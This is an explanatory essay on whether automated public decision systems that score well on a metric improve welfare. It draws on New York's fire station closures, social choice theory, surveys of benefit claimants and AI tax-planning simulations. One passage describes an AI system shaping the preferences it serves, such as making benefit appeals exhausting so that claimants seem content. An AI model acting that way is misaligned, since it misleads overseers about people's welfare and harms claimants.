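# Whether public decision systems that score better serve human welfare

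## What is claimed when a system is called better

Governments use automated systems to decide, or help decide, who receives a benefit, how many hours of home care a disabled person gets, which defendants wait for trial in jail and where public services go. Delegated governance means giving an automated system such a decision, or the power to make it by default. Officials usually defend the practice by citing a score that shows the system predicts more accurately, works faster or spends less than the people who did the job before. Whether the system also leaves the public better off is a separate question, which New York City faced more than fifty years ago.

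### The fire stations of New York

Between 1963 and 1968, fire alarms in New York nearly doubled, from 116,000 to 227,000, while the fire department's resources hardly grew. The city turned to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that grew out of analysis for the US Air Force. Kolesar, who was on the RAND team, recounts with Green in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (2004) that the analysts went to fires with the crews, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up the department's punch cards.

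A fire department exists to save lives and property, but the analysts measured how long a fire company (one engine or ladder truck with its crew) took to arrive. They knew this was a substitution. Carter and Ignall (1970), in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, discussed using internal measures, which describe the department's own working, as "proxies for global ones". Thomson (2012), a fire operations researcher, quotes the team's 1975 presumption that shorter response times would mean fewer deaths and less damage, "even though the magnitude of the effects is unknown".

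At the centre of the work stood a simple formula, the square-root law. In a district of area A with C companies, of which U are busy,

response time = k × √(A / (C − U)),

where k is a constant that depends on travel speed. Take two districts of equal size. One has sixteen free companies and an average response time of four minutes. The other has four free companies and therefore, by the formula, an average of eight minutes. Closing one company adds about 8 seconds in the first district and about 74 seconds in the second. On this arithmetic the cheap place to close a station is wherever stations stand closest together, and in New York they stood closest together where the city had most fires.

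*Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), an excerpt from their 1998 book, describes how the analysts applied the formula. They sorted the city into seven hazard classes, compared districts within each class, and marked those with faster than average response for cuts. From 1975, a second model identified the individual company whose closure would lengthen average travel least. RAND measured response time from when the firehouse door closed to when the truck reached the alarm box. Getting the first water onto the fire could take another two to ten minutes, and took longer in a crowded tenement than in a family house. The calculation did not include deaths, injuries or damage.

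In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and moved seven others. The RAND team's paper *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* attributed savings of over $5 million a year and a fairer spread of companies to that year's changes, which also included sending fewer trucks to less serious alarms. The city made further rounds of cuts as its budget crisis deepened. Green and Kolesar count 24 closed locations by 1978; Thomson counts 35 companies cut, 27 of them in the areas of highest need. Over the decade, 44 census tracts in the South Bronx lost more than half their housing to fire and abandonment, according to The Markup's *How Certain Algorithms to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, which draws on Joe Flood's book *The Fires*.

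Researchers dispute how much of that loss the closures caused. The Wallaces hold that the cuts set off an epidemic of building fires. The modellers rejected the charge in their 1980 reply, *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, and complained that the couple had been repeating the same allegations for more than three years. More recent work points to insurance. In *The Bronx Is Burning*, Ellen, Hartley and colleagues (2025) studied government-backed insurance plans that often paid owners more than a building's market value. They compared neighbourhoods in 26 cities before and after the plans began, in states with and without them, and estimated that the plans led to the loss of an average of 313 pre-war homes per census tract in affected neighbourhoods, about 30 percent of the 1950 stock. Zipp (2025), reviewing a history by Bench Ansfield in *The Uncertain History of the Bronx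 Fires*, adds that public housing, where no landlord could collect an insurance payout, rarely burned.

However, The Markup reports that the fire department attributed less than 7 percent of the fires to arson. That figure deserves little weight, because arson was hard to prove and insurers paid very suspicious claims. Ellen and colleagues have the most careful estimate in the dispute, but they estimated the effect of insurance, so the closures may still have made things worse, by an amount nobody has established.

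The modellers' assumption is easier to judge. In 1972 or 1973 Edward Ignall, one of the team, asked in a memo what a minute of response time was worth and proposed to find out from fire records. RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977) reported such a study of 115,000 structural fires from 1968 to 1970. In nine of the ten cases examined, the estimated share of fires already serious on arrival rose with the distance the first company had travelled. In frame and other non-fireproof buildings it typically rose by about 5 percent per mile. The analysts were therefore right about the direction of the effect, but the estimate of its size was published after most of the closures and was based on fires in a city that still had its old network of stations.

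### Degrees of delegation and the terms of the argument

RAND's role was formally advisory. *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems* (Walker, 1974), by one of the analysts, explains that the team gave a fire chief and a mayor figures on which to base their own decision. Advice is the weakest degree of delegation. In a stronger form, the system's decision takes effect unless an official overrides it in a particular case. In the strongest form, no official can change individual decisions. Software that rejects every applicant who lacks a listed qualification works this way if nobody reviews the rejections.

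How much authority a system has is independent of how engineers built it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, distinguishes software that applies rules people wrote, software that imitates past human judgements, and software that derives new rules from data. An agency could treat the output of any of these as advice or as binding.

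Six further terms recur in arguments about such systems, and the fire case supplies an example of each.

| Term | Meaning | In New York |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | The measure by which people judge how well a system performs | Average response time |
| Target | The quantity that designers build a system to predict | Travel time from firehouse to alarm box |
| Objective | The full function that a system maximises or minimises, including the weight on each kind of error | The smallest gap in response times between districts of one hazard class |
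| Proxy | A measurable quantity that people use in place of something that matters but is hard to measure | Response time, in place of lives and homes saved |
| Alignment | The degree to which what a system pursues matches the interests of the people it should serve | How well even response times served the residents of the South Bronx |
| Value specification | Stating what people care about precisely enough for a system to act on it | Fixing how much average speed to give up for more equal cover |

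Response time appears in several rows of the table, which is common in practice and makes the roles easy to confuse. People in a city can agree on the metric and still disagree about the objective. Walker imagines a city with ten fire companies and two regions of about equal size, one with many alarms and one with few. To minimise total response time, the city puts eight companies in the busy region and two in the quiet one. To equalise response times, it puts five in each. If the busy region has eight times as many alarms, the eight-two split minimises total response time under the square-root law, but people in the quiet region wait twice as long for a truck as those in the busy region. Moving to five and five cuts the quiet region's wait by 37 percent, lengthens the busy region's by 26 percent, and raises the total by 14 percent. Walker concludes that the problem has no single correct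 answer.

Kenneth Rider, another member of the team, later built a model in which one adjustable number set the balance between citywide speed and equality between regions. Green and Kolesar describe it as a tool that left the balance to managers' judgement. Choosing the number is a plain example of value specification, and mathematics cannot settle the choice. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) argues more generally that whoever writes down an objective has already made value judgements, and that optimising a decision does not make it legitimate. Rider's number also defines a crude social welfare function, a rule that combines the welfare of many people into one ranking of outcomes.

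### What counts as being better off

Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person. Philosophers have three main accounts of what it consists in, and the data an agency collected would depend on which account it followed.

On the experience account, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good to live. To measure this, the agency would ask people repeatedly over years how much fear, pain and enjoyment they feel. The account is attractive because it is hard to see how something could benefit a person without ever affecting their experience. The standard objection is a case of deception in which a man's friends secretly despise him and he never finds out. The account implies that he has lost nothing, but most people think he has lost something.

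On the preference account, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. To apply it, the agency would study people's choices, rankings, or willingness to pay. This leaves the judgement with the people concerned, which suits a democratic government. But people want some things out of ignorance, and they adjust their wants to what they expect to get. Tenants who have given up on repairs, for example, stop asking for them. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so rich residents' wish for a nearby fire station counts for more than poor residents' wish for one. Defenders reply that only informed preferences count, but those are much harder to observe.

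The third account holds that certain things are good for a person whether or not they enjoy or want them. Typical lists include health, knowledge, friendship and control over one's own life. An agency would count deaths, injuries, lost homes and displaced families, which are the easiest data to collect and check. But somebody has to write the list and decide how to weigh, for example, a lost friendship against a broken leg. The list may also count something as good for a person who does not care about it.

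The choice of account matters in Walker's example of the ten fire companies. Residents of the quiet region may feel safer with a station nearby, and may want one badly, even if their houses never catch fire. The experience account counts their feeling of safety, and the preference account counts their wish for a station. An agency that counts only deaths and burnt homes will find little benefit in placing a station there and will tend to favour the busy region. Response time itself is not part of anyone's welfare on any of the three accounts.

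### The argument for delegation

Set out in full, the argument for handing over a public decision runs as follows.

1. The system scores higher on a chosen metric than the people who now decide.
2. Over the range of conditions the system will reach, a higher score means higher welfare.
3. Nothing of value is lost by the change of decision-maker.
4. Therefore handing the decision to the system leaves people better off.

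Public debate tends to focus on the first premise, because a test can settle it. That premise alone supports no conclusion about welfare, because it doesn't mention welfare. The Markup retells a story from Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, who came to speed up a very slow database of veterans' disability claims. Officials soon told her that the problem was solved. They had redefined unacceptable delay as more than two minutes for a page to load, which improved the score but left the database as slow as before.

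The second premise can be false while the first is true, even without a trick in the definition. Suppose that, of the two equal-sized districts with sixteen and four fire companies, the denser one has twenty fires for every one in the other. A system judged on the average of the two districts' response times will close a station in the dense district, because that adds 8 seconds there instead of 74 in the sparse one. It will outscore any fire chief who would have closed the station in the sparse district. But with twenty fires in the dense district for each one in the sparse district, the system's choice adds 160 seconds of total delay, while the chief's adds 74.

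Past data does not settle the second premise either. Thomson mapped serious fires in New York from 2002 to 2010 and found that the areas with the fastest response also had the heaviest losses. This was because the city had put its fire companies where the fires were, so the correlation does not show that fast response harms people. The premise therefore has to be a causal claim about what happens to people when somebody changes the score. Thomson also found that the department's 2003 closures and 2011 plans, which were again based on average response times, repeated the pattern of the 1970s, with 21 of 26 cuts falling in or beside the areas with the most fires and medical calls.

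The range of conditions a claim covers also matters. RAND's figure of 5 percent per mile came from years when a neighbouring company was more likely to be close by. It could support closing one station, but it was poor evidence about closing several in the same part of the city, where each closure also leaves more work for the remaining crews. A relationship found in old records may also fail under a new policy because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once people use it as a target.

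The third premise is stronger than the argument needs. Something is nearly always lost when a decision changes hands, but a defender of delegation can still argue that the loss is smaller than the gain. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* suggests that the losses include the discretion to notice a fact that the rules did not foresee and the chance for people to point out an error to someone who can correct it. In one system for allocating home carers, a form asked whether the person had any foot problems, and the assessor entered "none" because the person was an amputee. Some lawyers argue that citizens have a right to whichever decision-maker is more accurate, but accuracy on that form's own terms would not have helped the amputee.

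Human discretion can also do harm, as it did in New York. The Markup reports that when the model's output pointed to closing a station in a politically influential neighbourhood, officials often left it open and made the cuts in areas that had already lost fire companies. Firefighters' unions and affected neighbourhoods sued over the closures and lost. Green and Kolesar write that the strength of the analysis behind the decisions helped the city win.

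## Deciding whose welfare counts and how to add it up

Closing fire stations in New York saved money for taxpayers across the city but lengthened the wait for people who lived near the closed stations. Most public decisions similarly help some people at the expense of others. Even an agency that knows exactly how a policy affected each person needs a rule for weighing one person's gain against another's loss before it can say whether the policy raised welfare overall. A social welfare function provides that rule.

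### One objective, many people

In *The Political Economy of AI*, the economist Kasy (2024) sets out four premises. AI systems maximise a single measurable objective. People have different and often conflicting objectives, so almost anything these systems do creates winners and losers. To judge the result for society, someone has to weigh the gains against the losses, and should do so openly. Finally, only democratic control of the systems' objectives, data and computers can align them with social welfare.

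The premise about a single objective fits software that learns from data better than software that applies written rules, since a benefits formula may have no stated objective. But the formula still leaves some people better off and others worse off, so the need to compare their gains and losses remains. The premise about democratic control is easier to dispute. Kasy supports it partly by pointing out that companies pursue profit, a point that matters less when a government agency runs the system, and partly by treating self-determination as a goal in itself. A reader could accept the other three premises and still want a court or an expert commission to choose the objective.

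Before adding up welfare, somebody has to decide whose welfare to count. Kasy asks whether to include citizens, residents, everyone alive, future generations or animals. In practice, an agency may settle this accidentally by counting only the people in its database. Suppose a benefits office judges itself by the average welfare of its current claimants. It can raise that average by cutting off the worst-off claimant, because she then drops out of the figures, even though her life gets worse. The office can prevent this by fixing the group before the policy starts and following everyone in it.

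That remedy fails when a policy affects who will be born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the best-known difficulty, which Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If only total welfare counts, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can rank above a smaller population of very happy people. One proposed solution is to count only the welfare above some critical level. The problem can arise in decisions about climate or long-term public debt, but rarely does in decisions about bail or home care.

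### Three policies and three rules

Suppose an agency must choose one of three policies that affect three people, Dana, Eli and Fay. Suppose it also knows how well each person's life would go under each policy, expressed as a positive number.

| Policy | Dana | Eli | Fay | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | **6.33** | 4.33 | 1 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.67 | **5.65** | 5 |
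| C | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | **5.5** |

Policy A has the highest average. Policy B has the highest geometric mean, which for three people is the cube root of the product of their numbers. Policy C is best for whoever is worst off. Three officials who agree on every fact in the table could still recommend three different policies.

All three rules belong to one family, the power means. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, use it to define social welfare. For n people with welfare u₁ to uₙ,

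W = ((u₁^q + u₂^q + … + uₙ^q) / n)^(1/q).

The lower q is, the more weight the formula gives to the badly off. At q = 1 the result is the ordinary average. At q = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but the result approaches the geometric mean as q approaches 0. As q goes to minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest number. In the example, policy A comes first for any q above about 0.6, policy C for any q below about −6.6, and policy B for any q in between.

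The average treats a unit of welfare as equally valuable whoever receives it. Moving from B to A gives Dana and Eli three points each and takes four from Fay, which counts as an improvement because the gains total six points and the loss is only four. *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen's Nobel lecture (1999), gives a standard objection. Some people get less enjoyment from each dollar because of a disability. A government that maximises total enjoyment will give them less money than others, though many people think they should get more.

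Officials can easily confuse average money with average welfare. If an extra euro does more for a poor person than for a rich one, a government that maximises average welfare has a reason to favour the poor, but a government that only adds up money does not. Kasy notes that some models in law and economics add up money in this way, so that a euro for a billionaire counts as much as a euro for someone who is starving.

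The worst-off rule is a version of a principle that the philosopher John Rawls defended, although he applied it to resources such as rights and income, not welfare itself. The rule protects Fay completely, but it can impose large total losses on other people for a small gain to her. In moving from B to C, Fay gains half a point while Dana and Eli lose half a point each, and the rule would still favour C if a million people were in Dana's position. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes the rule as extreme and mentions relaxed versions that allow the worst-off to lose some welfare if others gain enough.

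The geometric mean depends on proportional changes, so doubling one person's welfare exactly makes up for halving another's. Moving from B to A raises Dana's and Eli's welfare by half but cuts Fay's by four fifths, and the product of their welfare falls to 45 percent of what it was. This is an attractive compromise until somebody's welfare reaches zero. The whole score then becomes zero, even if millions of other people are doing well.

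### What each rule has to know

Welfare has no natural unit like the metre, so an agency could record the facts in the example using different numbers. The next table shows which policy comes first when the numbers are changed in several ways while everyone's life stays the same.

| Change to the numbers | Best average | Best geometric mean | Best for the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
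| Multiply Fay's numbers by 3 | C | B | B |
| Add 10 to Fay's numbers | A | A | A |
| Add 10 to everyone's numbers | A | A | C |
| Take the square root of everyone's numbers | B | B | C |

To average people's welfare, an agency has to measure it in a common unit. Adding 10 to all of Fay's numbers doesn't change how the policies rank, because it adds the same amount to the total for every policy. Multiplying her numbers by 3 can change the ranking, because each point she gains or loses then counts three times as much. To use the average, the agency has to know how large Fay's losses are compared with Dana's gains, though it doesn't need to know which of them is better off.

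The worst-off rule, by contrast, only requires the agency to know who is worse off than whom, under each policy and between policies. Taking square roots changes the size of every gain and loss but keeps everyone in the same order, so the rule gives the same answer. Judging who is worse off is often easier than judging the size of gains and losses. Most officials would feel able to say that someone who cannot get out of bed without help is worse off than someone who waits an extra week for a payment, but few would feel able to say how many times worse.

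The geometric mean needs a meaningful zero point. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) shows that multiplying one person's numbers changes a comparison based on the sum but not one based on the geometric mean. Adding the same amount to everyone's numbers, however, can change the geometric mean's ranking. If we add 10 to every number in the table, Fay's fall from 5 to 1 becomes a fall from 15 to 11, which is a much smaller proportion, and policy A wins. An agency that uses the geometric mean must therefore say what a life at zero is like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, rules with q between 0 and 1 need a common unit as well as a fixed zero.

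### Arrow's theorem and Sen's reply

An agency could try to avoid these comparisons by asking people only to rank the options. Economists took this approach from the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins persuaded many of them that comparing one person's satisfaction with another's had no scientific basis, because no one can see into another person's mind.

Combining people's rankings also causes problems, because majority voting may never settle on one option. Suppose that Dana, Eli and Fay must share twelve hours of home care and each wants as many hours as possible. One plan gives them 8, 4 and 0 hours respectively, another gives 0, 8 and 4, and a third gives 4, 0 and 8. Eli and Fay outvote Dana to replace the first plan with the second. Dana and Fay then outvote Eli to replace the second with the third, and Dana and Eli outvote Fay to return to the first. Sen observes that majority voting tends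 to fail in this way when people are dividing something up.

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes far beyond majority voting. He considered any method that turns individual rankings into a ranking for society, and laid down five conditions:

- The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It ranks all the options without going round in circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
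- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

When there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two, no method meets all five.

Most voting systems violate the condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how voters rank those two. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which fifteen voters award points by rank, and option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter then changes her mind about other pairs of options but still prefers x to z, and x now beats z by 52 to 51. Voters therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences, since changing how they rank other options can change whether x or z wins.

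Sen replies that the problem comes from a lack of information. In the three-policy example, Dana and Eli rank A above B above C, and Fay ranks them the other way round. Their rankings would be the same if policy A gave Dana and Eli 6.1 each and Fay 4.9, but Fay would then lose a tenth of a point, instead of four, if A were chosen over B. A method that uses only rankings has to treat the two cases alike. Sen showed that measuring each person's welfare more finely does not help without comparisons between people. Once different people's levels of welfare can be compared, even roughly, the impossibility disappears. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, also regard richer information as the most promising way around the theorem.

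This leaves Robbins's doubt about whether anyone can make such comparisons. Sen answers that the comparisons need not be exact. Hardly anyone doubts that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. The same reasoning works for the three policies. Suppose one point of Fay's welfare is really worth w points of Dana's or Eli's. Policy A has the highest total when w is below 1.5, policy B when w is between 1.5 and 2, and policy C when w is above 2. An agency that is sure w lies between 0.5 and 1.4 can therefore apply the average and choose policy A, even though its measurements are poor.

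### Who chooses the rule

Sen's reply shows that several reasonable rules exist, but it doesn't determine which one to use. The economist Paul Samuelson held that society has to supply the social welfare function and that economists work out what follows from it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, quotes his 1947 view that economists may study the consequences of value judgements "whether or not they are shared by the theorist". On this view, a consultant can tell a government that policy A is better at q = 1 and policy B at q = 0, but has no special authority to choose q.

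In practice, Manski reports, economists who study realistic planning problems usually choose their welfare functions by combining guesses about society's values, research into what people prefer, and mathematical convenience. Convenience is a poor basis for deciding how much Fay's losses matter, and relying on it tends to lead to the average, the easiest of the three rules to work with.

Kasy describes social welfare in terms of weights, where each person's gain or loss counts in proportion to their weight. Even if a government has never stated its welfare function, one can work backwards from a policy to the weights that would justify it. Kasy treats these implied weights as a measure of whose interests have power. In Walker's imaginary city with ten fire companies, choosing five companies for each region over a split of eight and two makes sense only if a minute's delay at a fire in the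 quiet region counts at least 2.9 times as much as a minute's delay in the busy one. City leaders can then consider whether they would be willing to defend that figure in public.

People also have views about fairness that go beyond their own share. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) considers cases where individuals care about equality itself, and finds that the best policy depends on how strongly they care and on which kind of equality they want, such as equality for everyone or equality between groups. The paper concludes that researchers need to find out what people prefer. Research on benefit claims shows that deciding whose preferences to ask about is harder.

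### What claimants want and what others think they want

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants and non-claimants*, ran three online experiments in which AI decided benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejected more of them. In the first two, participants marked their preference for each combination of speed and error on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). In the American one, public servants took eight weeks, and the AI was one to six weeks faster and made 5 to 30 percent more false rejections. The British one concerned Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, with a four-week wait. In the last experiment, people chose between pairs of AI programs. The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to answer for themselves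 and the rest to answer from the other group's position.

| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987, of whom 20% claimants | 1,462, of whom 48% claimants | 800, of whom 50% claimants |
| Extra false rejections people accepted for speed | 2.4 percentage points per week saved | 5 points per week saved | 0.2 points per 1% cut in waiting time |
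| Difference between the groups | Claimants 5.9 points less willing to use AI | Claimants 5.7 points less willing | Claimants gave speed about half as much weight |
| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 points too willing | 4.2 points too willing | Overestimated concern for speed (by 8.2 points) and accuracy (by 4.9) |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 points too unwilling | No clear error | Underestimated concern for accuracy (by 8.0 points); no clear error on speed |

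The British experiment provides the best evidence that non-claimants understand claimants less well than claimants understand non-claimants. The researchers registered this prediction in advance, recruited nearly equal numbers of each group, and paid three pence for every guess within five points of the other group's average. Non-claimants still guessed wrong, and the researchers found no sign that having claimed other benefits or knowing a claimant helped. The first American experiment is weaker evidence because it was not registered in advance and its analyses were exploratory, as *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, notes. In the 2024 experiment, the asymmetry was only partial. Non-claimants misjudged claimants' concern about both speed and accuracy, but claimants made the larger error on accuracy, at 8.0 points against 4.9.

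In the 2024 results, claimants put slightly less weight on false rejections than non-claimants did, which complicates the explanation that their reluctance comes from fearing wrongful rejection more than others do. The large difference was over speed, the main benefit governments expect from AI in this field. Something besides speed and accuracy may also matter to claimants. In the British experiment, participants as a whole leaned slightly towards public servants even when the AI was equally fast and accurate, with an average answer of 45.4. Telling them that a claimant could appeal to a human made no clear difference.

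The gaps between claimants and non-claimants are modest compared with the differences among individuals. British answers had a standard deviation of 28.7 points when the AI and public servants performed equally well. But the gaps are large enough to affect how an agency should use a survey. In the first American sample, where one person in five was a claimant, the average answer for the whole population is about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'. An agency that sets its error rate by national opinion will therefore come closer to the wishes of non-claimants than to those of the people who use the service. It could give both groups equal weight, or ask only claimants, but it would then have to defend that choice to taxpayers.

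These experiments measured opinions about imaginary claims. On the preference account of welfare, such opinions are direct evidence of what would be good for people. On the other accounts they are much weaker evidence, and an agency would need to follow real claimants to see how delays and wrongful rejections each affect their lives.

### Is a standard of welfare paternalistic?

Critics call it paternalistic for a government to count health, housing or independence as good for people whether or not they want them, because officials are then putting their own idea of a good life in place of the citizen's. Counting only satisfied preferences seems more respectful. Dong and colleagues' results give the critics some support, because they show that well-placed outsiders misjudged what claimants wanted even when money depended on their accuracy.

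Counting preferences is not neutral either. Sen points out that people often come to terms with lasting deprivation, like the tenants who have given up on repairs. If a home care agency cuts visits for years and clients stop asking for more, the agency will score well on a measure of satisfied wants because its neglect has lowered their expectations.

Comparing how well different people's preferences are satisfied requires further judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes one person who is content with cheap food and another who is content only with caviar. If full satisfaction counts as the same level of welfare for both, an agency that wants to make them equally well off has to buy the caviar. If it refuses, it is judging which preferences deserve public money.

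People also have preferences about how others live. Sen describes a prudish man and a lewd man with one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each man may decide for himself whether to read the book, the prude leaves it alone and the lewd man reads it. Yet both would prefer the prude to read it. Satisfying everyone's preferences therefore conflicts with even a small sphere of personal freedom. The same conflict arises when taxpayers want a say in how benefit claimants spend their money, and a government has to decide whether such wishes count at all.

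Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, adds that AI systems can shape the preferences they serve. A system that persuades people, or makes some choices tiresome, can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. For example, if an automated process in a benefits office makes appeals exhausting, fewer people will appeal, and officials who judge preferences by behaviour will conclude that claimants are content.

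Ruan would instead count people's lasting ability to flourish, including their ability to refuse, to leave and to change their aims. Ruan's denial that this imposes one plan of life is only partly convincing, because the list of things to measure includes spiritual well-being, which many citizens would not want a government to assess. Sen's more modest approach looks at what people are able to do, so an agency would record whether a disabled man can leave his house without judging whether he should. It also considers more than income, since he may be able to do less than his neighbour with the same amount of money. Somebody still has to choose which abilities to record, and claimants are the obvious people to consult.

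Ruan also holds that gains to some people should not make up for losses that push others below a basic minimum. No power mean with a finite q contains such a limit, but an agency can add one. In the example of Dana, Eli and Fay, a minimum of 3 would rule out policy A, which leaves Fay at 1. B has the higher average of the two remaining policies. The agency can keep the simplest rule and still protect Fay if it can describe what a life at 3 is like and show that hers would not fall below that level.

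## Writing welfare directly into the objective

An agency that has chosen a social welfare function could make it the objective of an automated system, instead of a proxy such as response time. Researchers have tried this in simulated economies and online games, where they can calculate everyone's welfare exactly because they wrote the formula for it. Their systems often do well on the stated measure, but each measure leaves out things that matter to real people.

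### Tax rates in a simulated economy

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022) at the software company Salesforce built a small simulated economy. Four or ten workers gather wood and stone, trade them for coins and build houses, which earn more for skilled builders. At the start of each of ten tax years, a planner sets the tax rate for each income bracket, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The workers and the planner are neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and repeat those that raise their scores. A worker's score rises with coins, though each extra coin adds less, and falls with labour. The planner's score is a measure of social welfare.

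The researchers tried two such measures. One is the average of the workers' scores, with more weight on workers who earn less before tax. The other multiplies productivity by equality, which falls as the Gini coefficient rises. The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the earlier example of Dana, Eli and Fay, multiplying the average by one minus the Gini coefficient gives 4.6 for policy A, 5.4 for policy B and 5.5 for policy C, so this measure agrees with the worst-off rule. But it counts coins and not labour, so it also rises if everyone works to exhaustion to produce more.

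The product also fixes the trade-off between equality and productivity, since a 1 percent rise in equality makes up for a fall of about 1 percent in productivity. In the first version, *The AI Economist* (2020), the learned taxes raised equality by 47 percent compared with an economy without taxes and lowered productivity by 11 percent, so the product rose by 31 percent. By this measure, the same gain in equality would have justified losing as much as 32 percent of productivity. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is too much, and the simulation cannot settle the question.

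Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with an economy without taxes, a simplified version of US federal income tax, and a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, write the formula for the tax rate on an extra unit of income as

rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

G is the weight society puts on extra money for people above that income, a measures how quickly the number of people falls at higher incomes, and e is the elasticity, or how much people's income falls when the tax on it rises. With G at 0.2 and a at 1.5, for example, the best rate is 38 percent if e is 0.87 but 15 percent if e is 3.

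The researchers first tested the planner in a simpler economy, where 100 workers each chose how much to work and did not trade. The planner learned almost the same taxes as the Saez formula, which gives the right answer for such an economy. In the trading economy with four workers, it beat the formula by 8 percent on the weighted average and 12 percent on the product. With ten workers, the gains were 2 percent and 8.6 percent.

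The formula did worse because it leaves out how one person's response to a tax affects everyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder led that worker to buy less wood and stone. Prices fell, and the least skilled workers earned less, although the tax did not apply to them. A standard statistical estimate from the simulation's data put the elasticity at about 0.87, but the formula produced the most welfare with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues used the higher value in their comparison, so the planner beat the formula at its best setting.

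The size of the gain is harder to interpret because the workers' scores have no natural zero, so the 8 percent depends partly on where the scale starts. The choice of measure also affected which existing policy looked better. The Saez taxes always scored higher than the US taxes on the weighted average, but the US taxes often scored higher on the product.

A government would also struggle to explain the learned taxes to the people paying them. In the four-worker economy, the planner set its highest rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest rates just below and just above that range. The researchers could not give an intuitive reason for such schedules. According to the 2021 preprint by Zheng and colleagues, high earners learned to pay less tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. They did not do this under the US schedule, where rates rise steadily with income.

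The simulated workers have no children, illnesses or old age, and the government provides them with no schools or hospitals. The researchers say their conclusions are not meant for the real world. A follow-up, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), also declines to endorse using its learned policies in actual policymaking. The 2021 preprint also warns that someone could manipulate a larger version to increase inequality and hide behind an AI system's results.

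### Language models as tax planners

Karten and colleagues replaced the specially trained networks with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. The model acted as both the planner and up to 100 workers, whose skills were based on US census data. Each worker had a short biography, such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. In one version, a worker's utility, the paper's number for individual welfare, fell sharply whenever the model predicted that such a person would be dissatisfied with the tax. The welfare measure in that version therefore depended partly on the model's predictions about the political opinions of invented people.

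In this version, the planner's taxes scored 93 percent higher than the US schedule, while taxes found by a Saez-style search around the planner's solution scored 114 percent higher than the US schedule. A Saez schedule also scored higher than the planner's in a simpler version with three tax brackets. The paper's abstract describes the planner as improving on Saez solutions, but the planner scored lower in the paper's main comparisons. *TaxAgent* (2025), which also used a language model to set taxes, reports that its system produced the best social outcome of the four it tested, including Saez's. The two studies used different simulations, so their results can both be right, but together they give no general reason to prefer a language model to Saez's formula.

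A more basic problem with the objective that Karten and colleagues used is that it can rise when a worker becomes worse off and nobody else gains. It divides each worker's utility by their current pre-tax income and adds up the results, so that poorer workers count for more. A worker with an income of 100 and a utility of 10 contributes 0.10 to the total. If a tax change leads her to earn only 50 and her utility falls to 8, her contribution rises to 0.16. The designers could prevent this by fixing each person's weight before the policy starts.

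### Winning votes

Designers can avoid writing a formula for welfare by letting people vote on the results. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) of the AI company DeepMind took this approach in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Four people played an online investment game for real money. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three received equal amounts of between 2 and 10 coins each. Players could keep their coins or put them into a common fund, which grew by 60 percent before a referee shared it out. After ten rounds under each of two referees, the players voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

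Sharing the fund badly also shrinks it. If everyone gets an equal share, players do better by keeping their coins and sharing in what others contribute. If players get back what they put in plus growth, the richest player gains most. *Deep mechanism design*, a later review of this line of research, explains that when players start with unequal amounts, the poorer majority dislikes the second arrangement, while equal sharing gives the richest player little reason to contribute.

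The researchers trained neural networks to imitate earlier participants. They then used reinforcement learning to find the sharing rule that won the most votes from these simulated players, and tested it on new people. The rule rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, and paid almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

| Rival way of sharing the fund | Votes for the learned rule |
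|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| In proportion to the coins each player contributed | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of their coins each player contributed | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on simulated players who only maximised their own returns | 57.2% |
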